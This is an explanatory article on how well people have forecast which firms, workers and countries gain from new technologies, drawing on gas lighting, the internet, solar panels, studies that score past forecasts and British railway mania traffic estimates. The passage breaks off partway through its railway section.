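# How Well Have People Predicted Who Wins From a New Technology?

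## What a forecast of winners claims

A forecast of winners is a prediction of which firms, industries, workers, places or countries will gain from a new technology and which will lose. An adoption forecast covers only whether the technology will work and spread, and by when. People made both kinds of forecast about railways, electricity, the internet and mobile phones, and investors, governments and students choosing a trade now act on similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI).

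A forecast that a technology will succeed can be right while a forecast of who will gain or lose from it is wrong. In October 1878, many British gas shares fell by five to ten per cent after Thomas Edison announced that he could divide electric light among many small lamps, as The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that week. Electric light did eventually replace gas light, but the forecast that gas companies would lose was early and incomplete. One London gas company was still growing and proposing a 12% dividend at its 1892 meeting, according to The Open University's *It's 1892, and the future's bright for gas lighting*. The industry went on to sell gas for fires, hot water and cooking, as National Grid's *Competition from Electricity 1870* describes.

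### Six claims in one forecast

The people who sold gas shares that week ran several predictions together. A full forecast of winners contains six:

1. The technology works, at a quality and cost that buyers will accept.
2. It spreads by a stated date.
3. Its spread changes demand for a named product.
4. Named parties gain or lose from that change.
5. The parties that gain keep the gain.
6. The gain is not yet priced in.

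One example illustrates most of the terms used in the later claims. Suppose a company builds a toll bridge across a river served by a ferry. The ferry company is the incumbent, meaning a firm or industry already serving the market when the technology arrives. A first-order effect is what the technology does directly to its makers, its users and the product it replaces. Here, the bridge company collects tolls, drivers cross in two minutes, and the ferry loses passengers. A second-order effect is what those changes then do to others. The café at the ferry landing loses customers, and farmland on the far bank rises in price. A complement is a good or service that becomes more valuable when used with the new technology, as a car does when there is a bridge to drive it over.

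Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. A driver who would have paid £5 to cross a bridge but pays a £2 toll gets £3 of surplus. Value capture is the part of the gain that the bridge company keeps as profit instead of passing it to drivers through a lower toll. If a rival opens another bridge nearby and the toll drops to 50p, the driver's surplus rises to £4.50 and the first company's value capture shrinks, however useful its bridge is. A forecast is priced in when the share price already reflects it, so being right earns nothing extra. For example, someone who buys the bridge company's shares the week after the council approves the plan pays a price that already reflects the expected tolls.

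Second-order effects are much harder to foresee than direct ones. A longer article in the same 1878 issue of The Spectator tried to predict several. It expected cheap light to bring demands for night work in trades that darkness had protected. It also considered a rumour that Edison would soon distribute a new source of power, which would threaten coal owners, railway owners and machine makers, but dismissed the rumour as "dreams". The magazine was wrong about both the technology and its effect on coal. Electric power did come, and British power stations burned coal to make it, so coal owners gained a large customer.

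### How each claim can hold while the next one fails

Even the claim that a technology "works" leaves open a question about its cost. By January 1880 Edison had lamps burning at his workshop in Menlo Park, New Jersey, and *Mr. Edison's New Achievement*, in The Spectator, largely accepted that they worked. But it doubted the price, reportedly one-fortieth that of gas, because it suspected that the estimate left out the wages of the workers needed to tend the steam engines.

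A technology can work and still become common decades later than predicted. In 1970 AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone network, began selling the Picturephone, a desk set with a small black-and-white screen. Its officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s (*Invention & Technology*, *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*). The company thought the service "may be a billion dollar business by 1980" (NYU Poly Archives, *The Picturephone Mod II*). A year after the launch in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets, and in 1973 AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationwide. Each set needed three pairs of wires where a telephone needed one, the picture took about 300 times the bandwidth of the voice, and nobody could use a set unless the other party had one too. *Invention & Technology* adds that most people do not want to be seen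 while they talk. That explanation now looks weaker than the others, since video calls did become common, over computers and mobile phones, some forty years after AT&T's dates.

Correctly predicting how fast a technology will spread is not enough to predict its effect on demand for other products. In 1975 *Business Week* predicted that most office record-handling would be electronic by 1990, and George Pake of Xerox, the copier company, expected a screen and keyboard on office desks by 1995. Pake was right about the screens, but demand for paper grew, though many people had inferred it would fall. The Christian Science Monitor's *What ever happened to the paperless office?* reports that American paper sales grew 6 to 7% a year in the early and mid-1990s, when cheap desktop printers had made paper a complement of the computer. Thirty years after the prediction, sales of plain office paper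 were still growing, though more slowly. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, told the newspaper that video conferencing had likewise increased business travel, but he offered this as common sense and gave no figures.

A forecaster who also gets demand right must still work out who benefits, because most of the firms in a booming industry can fail. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999) gives the investor Warren Buffett's count of at least 2,000 makes of car in the United States, where only three American car companies were left by the 1990s. He also found about 300 aircraft makers between 1919 and 1939, of which only a handful survived. Buffett concluded that losers are sometimes easier to pick than winners, and that the obvious bet in 1900 was against the horse, since the country had 21 million horses then and 5 million in 1998. Losers can be harder to pick among companies,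 though, because a company can change its line of business, as the gas companies did.

An industry can gain from a technology without keeping the gains, and airlines are the standard example. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, expects them to carry 5.1 billion passengers in 2026 and earn a net profit of $4.50 on each. It puts their return on invested capital at 4.3%, against a cost of capital (roughly, what investors could expect elsewhere for the same risk) of 8.5%. Passengers pay about 26% less for an average return trip than in 2016, after inflation. War in the Middle East and expensive fuel make 2026 an unusually poor year, and a trade association has reasons to stress how little its members earn. But the return in 2025 was only 6.6%, and Buffett estimated that the total profit of all American airlines from the start of aviation to 1992 was zero.

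British railways show the same pattern over a longer period. In *Tracking the net effect of innovation*, the economist John Kay looks at the Great Western Railway, one of the best railway investments of its time. An investor who bought at the start and held until 1913 earned about 5% a year. Kay cites estimates by the economic historian Gary Hawke that the benefits of rail passenger services in Britain were five times the total earnings of the railway companies. Kay argues that competition and regulation reduced the margins of the successful lines in particular, because rivals and Parliament had a reason to target them. So the forecasts of economic transformation were correct, but most of the value went to passengers and other businesses.

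Even a firm that keeps its gain can be a bad purchase. Cisco makes the equipment that carries data between computers, and its revenue grew by nearly 60% a year from 1995 to 2000. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. According to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*, analysts then expected its sales to grow by more than 35% in each of the next two years, which would have added over 80%. Instead, sales shrank in the financial years 2002 and 2003, and the shares lost nearly 90% of their value. The internet did remake the economy, and *Critical infrastructure for the AI era* (Estrada, 2026) describes Cisco as still a large, profitable, slower-growth vendor. But the share price did not pass its old closing high until December 2025, when orders for AI data centres helped to lift it. A buyer at the peak was right about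 every claim except the last, about price, and waited more than 25 years to break even before dividends and inflation.

Each added claim makes the whole forecast less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the six claims an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold. The whole forecast then has a chance of 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Even at 90% for each claim, the total is only 53%. A thematic fund, which buys the shares expected to gain from one trend, depends on all six claims. A forecast that some occupation will shrink depends on only the first four, which at 80% each have a joint chance of about 41%. The percentages are made up, but a forecast of winners is always less likely than the adoption forecast it includes.

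The chain also leaves out some of the people who gain. Kay judges that the greatest beneficiaries of the British railway boom were the promoters who floated the companies, some of them fraudsters. Most of the lines that promoters proposed at the height of the boom were never built, so these people profited from the technology's reputation without needing it to spread along their own routes.

### What counts as winning

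"Gain" in these claims can mean at least six things. Output is how much an industry makes. Profit is what remains of revenue after costs. Shareholder return is dividends plus the change in share price, relative to the price paid. Wages are what workers earn, and jobs are how many workers there are. National power is a country's ability to supply itself and to bargain with others that depend on it. People who argue about whether a country or an industry "won" often mean different kinds of gain.

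The Chinese solar industry has won on output but lost on profits. S&P Ratings (China)'s *China's Photovoltaic Industry* (2026) puts China's share of the world market above 80% at every stage of manufacturing, from raw polysilicon to finished panels, and above 95% for silicon wafers. The same expansion ruined profits because it created far more capacity than the world needed. By the end of 2024 Chinese factories could make more than 1,100 gigawatts of panels a year, while the world installed about 530. Prices fell below 0.69 yuan per watt, the least it cost leading manufacturers to make an efficient panel, excluding depreciation. Most of the companies lost money that year, and they have not recovered. The largest together lost more than 10 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 (PV Tech, *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*, 2026).

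Workers lost too. Five of the biggest manufacturers shed some 87,000 staff in 2024, 31% of their workforces on average, according to a review of company filings in The Japan Times. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the shake-out will leave a tougher core of Chinese firms with a technological lead, and so strengthen the Chinese state's position over the long term. That is another forecast that depends on several claims, and its outcome is still open. The claim that China won on output also needs a date, because Chinese panel production fell by 35% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Caixin Global (2026). Somebody who predicted in 2010 that China would win in solar panels was right about the country and the product, but the prediction would have been bad advice for an investor counting on the manufacturers'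 profits or a worker looking for a secure job.

We can learn little about shareholder returns from solar panels, because shareholders can do well while an industry shrinks or badly while it grows. Railways fell from 63% of the value of the American stock market in 1900 to less than 1% today, yet Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, find that railway shares beat both the American market as a whole and newer technology competitors over that period. A likely reason is that investors kept underestimating railways and so paid less for the shares, the reverse of what happened with Cisco. The figures start in 1900, so they leave out the returns of anyone who bought in the booms of the nineteenth century.

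Jobs and wages can diverge in the same way. Building the Great Western Railway employed tens of thousands of labourers, for less than £1 a week each. By Kay's account, the first act of the company's 24 non-executive directors was to vote themselves £1,000 a year apiece.

### The four historical cases

The table gives the dates for the four technologies whose forecasts have had time to come true or fail. The railway dates come from Kay. For electricity, Ptak (2008) dates the modern power grid from the opening of Edison's Pearl Street station, which served about a square mile of lower Manhattan. Electric light then took far longer to reach most homes than the investors of 1878 feared. In 1900 it was still comparatively unimportant for domestic lighting everywhere, according to the economic historian Leslie Hannah in *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900*. It replaced gas gradually over the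 following half-century, according to the National Gas Museum's *Gas lighting*. The internet is older than the web browsers that brought ordinary users online, but its row begins with them because the forecasts about companies date from then.

| Technology | Service opens to the public | Height of the excitement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways (Britain) | 1825, Stockton to Darlington | Mid-1830s, then the "mania" that peaked in 1845 | Main intercity lines open by the mid-1840s; most lines proposed in 1845 never built |
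| Electricity (lighting) | September 1882, Pearl Street, New York | 1878 to 1882 | Gas still lights London and Paris in 1900; electric light replaces it by about 1950 |
| Internet | 1993–94, first popular web browsers | 1995 to March 2000 | Share prices collapse by late 2002; Cisco regains its 2000 price in December 2025 |
| Mobile phones | 1983, first commercial cellular network in the United States | 1990s and 2000s | Apple launches the iPhone in 2007, and smartphones displace the earlier handsets |

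## Scoring old forecasts: the method and the large studies

How far to trust a forecast of winners depends on how often such forecasts have come true, but most people judge this from anecdotes. In a popular one, William Orton, president of the Western Union Telegraph Company, turned down an offer to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in late 1876. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* calls him "the man who made the worst decision in American business history". But Michael Wolff, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (1976), thought that what happened "wasn't so ridiculous after all".

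Whoever is right about Orton, we can learn little about forecasters in general from his case, because people remember it only for how it ended. Hindsight selection means judging forecasters by remembered quotations, which over-represent forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong. Luke Muehlhauser found this problem in his 2019 review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Writers listed a few prescient predictions if they thought such forecasting was possible, or a few terrible ones if they thought it was impossible.

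### How to score a set of forecasts

A fair score takes four steps, in this order:

1. Collect every forecast from a defined source, such as a whole book.
2. Write down what would count as true, and by when.
3. Give the forecasts to judges who did not pick them.
4. Compare the result with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat.

The source of the forecasts comes first because a forecaster who chooses his own examples can make almost any record look good. The software engineer Dan Luu gives the arithmetic in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has a hit rate (the share that came true) of 4%, but can still advertise 20 correct predictions. A list of successes without the total number of predictions is therefore a warning sign. Elon University and the Pew Internet Project avoided this selective reporting by building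 an archive of predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995. *Why Predictions Matter* (Anderson, 2005) introduces the book based on that archive.

Even a well-defined sample can lose forecasts before they are scored. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 published reports and judged 761 of them clear enough to check, but could determine the outcomes of only 435. If the other 326 were wrong more often than those 435, the published hit rate is too high.

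The second step matters because a scorer who decides what a forecast meant after the event can usually find a meaning that came true. Some old forecasts need no interpretation, such as a 1980 projection, in a report to the American president, that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Others are vague. A 1964 forecast said that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that "wide access" might mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and that each reading comes true in a different decade. Mullins found a 1964 forecast that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in service since 1942, so her researchers assumed that they were misreading the forecast. When competent judges disagree widely about a forecast, its wording is often the cause.

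Independent judges are needed because forecasters score their own predictions generously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that a business associate of Kurzweil's had cited for this figure and judged 4 of its 59 predictions correct, or 7%. But Luu both chose and judged the predictions in his essay, so his own figures also need some caution.

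Without a baseline, a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Someone who predicted failure for every make of car that Buffett counted would have been right almost every time without knowing anything about cars. The psychologist Philip Tetlock addressed this by asking experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guesses would be right a third of the time, so an expert shows skill only by doing better than that. For forecasts of winners, a sensible baseline might be that today's leader stays the leader, or the usual survival rate of new firms.

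### Scoring forecasts that state probabilities

If the forecaster gave probabilities, a scorer can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose that before the toll bridge from the previous section was built, a forecaster made four claims about it.

| Claim | Stated probability | What happened | Squared gap |
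|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opens on time | 0.9 | True (1) | 0.01 |
| The ferry closes | 0.8 | False (0) | 0.64 |
| The toll stays above £1 | 0.7 | True (1) | 0.09 |
| The café at the landing closes | 0.6 | False (0) | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.10, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.275. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, because every gap is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. So the forecaster did worse than if he had said 50% for every claim, even though he was right about the bridge and the toll. More than half of his penalty comes from the ferry, where he was confident and wrong. If he had given that claim 50%, he would have scored 0.178, which is better than 0.25.

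Old technology forecasts almost never include probabilities, so people who score them mostly report hit rates. Two forecasters who were each right half the time get the same hit rate, even if one claimed 50% confidence and the other claimed near-certainty.

### Five large studies

George Wise did the earliest of the large studies, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976). He compared Americans' predictions about technology with what had happened by the 1970s. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

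In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight technologists rate each forecast on a scale from "Bingo" to "What?". They judged about 45% of the forecasts correct. The highest rated included the pervasive business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, and the lowest rated were human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were judged correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. Albright attributed this difference to the falling cost and rising power of computers, which were already visible in 1967.

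Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2017) considers other readings but thinks they probably expected that share of them to come true, which makes them hugely overconfident. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score was 0.45. Giving every forecast a 50% chance would have scored a better 0.25.

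The highest scores are in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Between four and ten army scientists marked each forecast from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

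Several of their choices made a high score easier to reach. They dropped vague forecasts, and they counted a technology as available if any advanced country had a tested system, whether or not an army had adopted it. Where the judges disagreed, the two researchers decided the score themselves. They also made a high score harder to reach by removing every "if" and "possibly" from the original wording. The list contains one forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft and another that no such guns would be available, so at most one of the two could be marked correct. Kott and Perconti worry most that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on the list predicting them. Someone who fails to foresee a technology will also fail to foresee which firms it makes rich.

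The remaining two studies come from one research group. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine features that might affect accuracy, and only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a significant difference. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, and quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when. Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then repeated the study for Open Philanthropy with forecasts of ten years or more, adding subjects such as population, energy and the economy. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, and expert forecasts succeeded 16% of the time. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the research institute RAND, so the 16% may reflect the quality of that report more than the quality of the method.

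| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Came true, or on the way to it, by the 1970s | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 from 1967, for 2000 | Judges' average rating of "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Happened close to the stated date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
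| Mullins | 435 on six subjects, ten years ahead or more | Happened close to the stated date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s, for 2020 | A working system existed by 2020 | Average mark of 0.76 |

"Close" in the third and fourth rows means within 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 that something will happen in 2000 succeeds if it happens between 1997 and 2003. If it happens in 1994, Fye and Mullins count the forecast as a failure, but Kott and Perconti would give it full marks. Differences in scoring rules like these probably explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%, and none of the five figures is the single accuracy rate for technology forecasts.

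### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

Two writers scored well-known futurists in 2022 and reached nearly opposite verdicts. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists, but several of them had made predictions that were too vague, too few or too far ahead to score. He could give a meaningful accuracy rate for only three: the physicist Michio Kaku (3%), Kurzweil (7%) and the business writer Patrick Dixon (10%). Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, looked at the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, searched 475 files of this non-fiction for predictions. Of those Arb could settle, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky was defending the use of long-range forecasts about AI at the time, so he had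 a reason to hope for a respectable result.

Luu and Arb scored different people under different rules. Luu read each prediction exactly as written, counted near misses as wrong and refused to score claims that something "may" happen. Arb set aside near misses and ambiguous cases. Counting these as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%, still several times Luu's figures. Luu says he would also have rejected many predictions that Arb marked right, including one that computers "may well" come to foster human creativity.

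The two also disagreed about how to combine judges' grades. In 2020 volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a five-point scale from true to false. By Luu's account, Karnofsky counted 12% of them as true, a figure that comes from pooling all the volunteers' grades. Luu averaged the grades for each prediction and found three that rounded to "true". Another writer reworked the same grades in *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, and found six predictions true by the median grade and 14 by the most common grade. The same grades thus give a hit rate of anywhere from 3% to 13%, depending on how they are combined. Some of the spread comes from loose wording. The most common grade for a prediction about hearing implants was "true", but many volunteers marked it false, probably because they had different ideas of what "widely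 used" meant.

Neither man had a baseline, and Karnofsky admits that "fine" is a judgement call. Arb instead rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from the common opinion of its day. On the difficult ones, Clarke got 14 right out of 24, Asimov 10 out of 21 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. These results separate Heinlein from the other two more sharply than the overall rates do, but the raters had to guess at past opinion and already knew how things had turned out. Karnofsky also points out that a forecaster who gets 40 to 50% of interesting predictions right may be worth hearing and still be foolish to state them with 90% confidence, a distinction that applies to Kahn and Wiener.

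### What survives Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser read most of these studies and commissioned the one by Mullins, then concluded that he could learn little of value from them. The forecasts were vague, nearly all lacked probabilities, and nobody could say how hard they had been to get right. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. Even for the most prominent forecasting exercises, he found no sign that anyone involved had later checked the results.

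He also doubted the baselines in Fye and Mullins, with good reason. Mullins compared her forecasts with a random guess, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. Her calculation assumes the event could fall anywhere in a span of 59 years, but even a careless guesser would usually know more than that. She concluded that every method beats the guess, but her test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that doesn't prove the method is better. In her sample, expert judgement succeeded 17% of the time, slightly less often than the guess.

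These objections mean that the overall hit rates don't measure skill. They matter less for comparisons within one study, where the same judges applied the same rules to two groups of forecasts, although one group may still have been easier. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing did better than forecasts about most other technology. This advantage applies to forecasts of what the machines will be able to do, and mostly doesn't extend to forecasts of their consequences. In 1998, Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005.

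### Predicted effects and predicted technologies

Wise found that predictions of what a technology would do to society were significantly less accurate than predictions that the technology would arrive. This comparison is the most useful one for forecasts of winners, because such forecasts are always predictions of effects.

Arb's figures allow a second test of the same point, because Arb marked which predictions concerned only what a technology could do. On those, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein together had 110 right and 106 wrong, or 51% right. On how technology would interact with the economy or culture, they had 61 right and 112 wrong, or 35% right. All three did worse on effects, and Asimov's drop was the largest, from 73% to 32%. Clarke supplied most of the predictions, so the combined figures are largely his. Mullins found a wider gap, with 37% success for technology forecasts and 18%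 for economic ones. The economic forecasts she scored came largely from broad studies of the world economy, so they are only distantly related to claims about which companies or trades will gain.

By these two counts, people foresaw effects between half and about two-thirds as often as they foresaw technologies. Nobody has done the same count for forecasts about named firms or occupations over a long period and a range of technologies. Those forecasts are more specific than most of the effects in these samples, so they could well be right less often.

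The fullest study of predicted social effects, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers one invention. It compares what people expected the telephone to do, from 1876 to the Second World War, with what it did. Pool wanted to know who had foreseen the effects and how. The best forecasters were mostly people building the business, who combined knowledge of the device with an analysis of who would pay for it. In 1878 Bell described to investors a network that would link homes, shops and factories through a central office, when most telephones were still connected in pairs by private lines. Elisha Gray, a rival inventor with comparable technical skill, had seen little commercial value in a talking telegraph.

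Pool's result can be reconciled with Wise's. Wise found that technical expertise barely helped, but Pool's successful forecasters had commercial knowledge as well as technical expertise. Bell and his partners also had an advantage over outside forecasters, because they could build the network they had predicted. Luu also credits deep knowledge of a field, citing a programmer at Google and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s. But he picked these people from memory because they had been right, which is hindsight selection, as he partly concedes.

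Pool argued that the telephone helped companies to put their offices in city-centre skyscrapers, away from their factories, but also helped families to move out to the suburbs. People could point to evidence for predicting either that it would fill the cities or that it would empty them. To predict which places would win, a forecaster needed to say which effect would be larger, and by when.

### Whether longer forecasts are less accurate

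Studies disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate as they reach further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones. Mullins, using the same 30% rule, found no such fall, with accuracy of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond 20.

Part of the explanation is that the rule is more lenient to long forecasts. The window is six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 18 years wide for a 30-year one, so a level hit rate means that the typical error in years grew with the length of the forecast. Mullins also had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so she could not have seen a decline during the first decade. Neither point explains why 37% of her technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 14% of Fye's long forecasts. The choice of documents may matter more than the length of the forecast. In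 Mullins's sample, 68% of the forecasts in a NASA report on space succeeded, compared with 16% of those in the RAND report.

Kurzweil's predictions allow a cleaner comparison because he made them in 1999 for both 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky reports that volunteers found about as many true as false for 2009, but for 2019 they found almost three false predictions for every true one. Only eight people graded the 2009 predictions, and most of them skipped many, but the drop in accuracy is in the same direction as the one Fye found.

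Tetlock's research on political and economic questions suggests that accuracy can decline much sooner. He has written that his experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out, but when Muehlhauser checked the scores, he found a smaller drop than he had assumed. In a later tournament, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. The best forecasters did much better than chance that early, and about as well as they did four months before the close.

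Luu suggests that technology forecasts might hold up for longer because many of them concern only whether an existing trend will continue, which is easier to predict than a particular event such as a revolution. If he is right, looking further ahead should reduce accuracy less for forecasts of falling costs or spreading use than for forecasts of which company will lead, because leadership depends on decisions that rivals have yet to make. An investor could then reasonably trust a 20-year adoption forecast more than a five-year forecast of the winning firm.

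## Checking the demand: railway forecasts

In 1845 British railway enthusiasts expected railways to replace most of the country's toll roads, which implied a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles. They expected to have this network by about 1850, with enough paying traffic to support it. Britain did have about 20,000 miles of railway by 1913, decades later than they had forecast. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko pieced these expectations together from newspapers, pamphlets and parliamentary records in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), and he argues that investors could have known better.

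The Railway Mania was a boom in railway shares, and then in railway building, from about 1844 to 1847. Each new line needed an Act of Parliament, since only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Between 1844 and 1846 Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of line, when Britain had started with little more than 2,000 miles in service. Private investors supplied nearly all the money. Buyers of new shares paid a small deposit and then owed the rest in instalments while the company built the line. Railway share prices doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to *Railway Mania* (2011), a post on a financial history blog. They then fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to the index used in Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012).

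### Revenue and cost per mile

The simplest check on a railway demand forecast is to divide the expected yearly revenue per mile by the building cost per mile. Promoters typically told investors that a mile of new line would cost about £20,000 and bring in about £2,000 a year in fares and freight charges, or 10% of its cost. Many investors hoped for £3,000. The lines actually cost 50 to 100% more than promised, and most of the new ones seem to have brought in between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. Their yearly revenue was therefore between 2.5% and 5% of their cost, and the companies had to pay for fuel, staff and repairs out of that before they paid any interest or dividends. The revenue range is an estimate because companies merged so often that Odlyzko had to work mainly from industry totals, in which busy older lines hide the poor results of the new ones.

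The East Anglian Railway is an extreme case, but its figures are unusually complete. Three small lines around Ely and King's Lynn merged in 1847 to form the company. The land there was cheap and flat, so the promoters' initial estimates were low.

| | Plans put to Parliament | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles |
| Building cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 by the end of 1848 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 in 1855 |
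| Revenue as a share of cost | 12.2% | 3.7% |

The promoters had allowed about 37% of revenue for running expenses, which would have left a yearly profit of 7.7% on the money spent. With the same allowance, the line as built would have earned about 2.4%, when government bonds paid 3 to 3.5%. The cost error reduced the return more than the revenue error did. Revenue would have been 5.8% of cost if only the cost forecast had been wrong, and 7.8% if only the revenue forecast had been wrong. The 1855 figure also makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because by then the line had had several years to build up traffic.

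Lines that Parliament approved late in the boom did much worse than earlier ones, probably because promoters had built the best routes first. A shareholders' committee at the York and North Midland Railway calculated what each group of the company's lines earned after interest. Odlyzko reports that lines approved before 1845 earned 7.65%, those approved in 1845 earned 4.15%, and those approved in 1846 earned 0.07%. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in the company that had originally cost £50 and at one time stood at £120. At the end of 1849 they were worth £20.

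### How forecasters counted the traffic

The people who estimated revenue for new railways were known as traffic takers, and they used a method that Parliament had accepted since the early 1830s:

1. Post observers beside the roads along the route, day and night for two weeks, to count the stage-coaches.
2. Allow ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach.
3. Double the total, because the first railways had attracted more travellers than the coaches they replaced.
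4. Assume that each passenger pays about two old pence a mile (there were 240 to the pound).
5. Add the freight that already moves by road in the same direction and would switch to rail.

The answer served for every future year, since few people in the 1840s expected traffic to keep growing.

The method had a good record of predicting revenue. The historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 forecasts for six prominent lines with their results in 1843. Revenue had reached 80% of the forecast, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 it was within 5 or 10% of the forecasts made in that period. But the lines cost 204% of the estimates to build, so they earned 4.5% on their capital in 1843 instead of the forecast 10.3%.

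But the revenue forecasts were right partly by luck. In early 1843 the railway between Edinburgh and Glasgow carried 50% more passengers than its promoters had forecast, but they paid 35% less per mile than expected and their journeys were 20% shorter. Together, these errors left passenger revenue about a fifth below forecast. Traffic then kept growing, which the forecasters had not expected either, and in the year to June 1845 passenger revenue was £82,300, against a forecast of £82,600. When errors cancel out like this, a forecaster's past accuracy is weak evidence that the next forecast will be right.

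In the 1840s the errors in the forecasts stopped cancelling out, and Odlyzko thinks the main reason was double counting. Suppose coaches carry 100 people a day between two towns, and three companies each plan a railway that those people could use for part of the journey. Each company's traffic taker counts the same 100 people and doubles the number, so the three forecasts add up to 600 passengers a day instead of the 200 the method allows for. Parliamentary committees often asked whether the forecasts allowed for rival schemes, and the traffic takers usually said no. For example, the promoters of the branch to Harrogate, a spa town in Yorkshire, expected to have the town to themselves and to take £20,000 a year. Three lines served Harrogate in the end, and the branch took £10,557.

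Hardly anyone noticed the weakness, because the public believed that railways had always beaten their forecasts. Traffic was routinely said to have "exceeded the most sanguine expectations", which was true of passenger numbers but not of revenue. Samuel Smiles, a railway company secretary who later became famous for writing about self-help, published a table of 13 established lines that had carried 230% of their forecast passengers in 1846, but he did not compare their revenue or profit. Passengers were making shorter and cheaper trips than the forecasters had assumed, so passenger numbers were a poor guide to revenue.

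### Long lines and short trips

Planners also misjudged where the demand was. Promoters liked direct lines, which took the straightest possible route between two big cities and bypassed the towns in between, because they assumed that most revenue came from people travelling the whole way. Sir Robert Peel, prime minister at the height of the Mania, was also enthusiastic, and at the opening of one direct line in 1847 he compared its route to a straight Roman road (Odlyzko 2016, *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*). The Times warned at the end of 1844 that lines would earn less if they left out the traffic in between, but a year later it complained that there were too few direct lines.

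Most passengers made short trips. The Manchester and Leeds Railway was 60.6 miles long, and its business plan implied an average journey of 31.1 miles, but the actual average in the first half of 1843 was 14.4 miles. A direct line therefore had few end-to-end passengers, and few people lived beside it to make shorter trips. Companies also built or bought unprofitable branch lines because they expected these to bring long-distance passengers to the main route. E. D. Chattaway, a manager at the North British Railway, wrote in 1855 that its branches had "sucked it financially dry".

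At least three people had worked this out before most of the money was spent:

- John Hawkshaw, a civil engineer, described railways as a network for local service in an 1838 report on the Great Western Railway, whose shareholders rejected his advice. He had no figures on journeys to support him.
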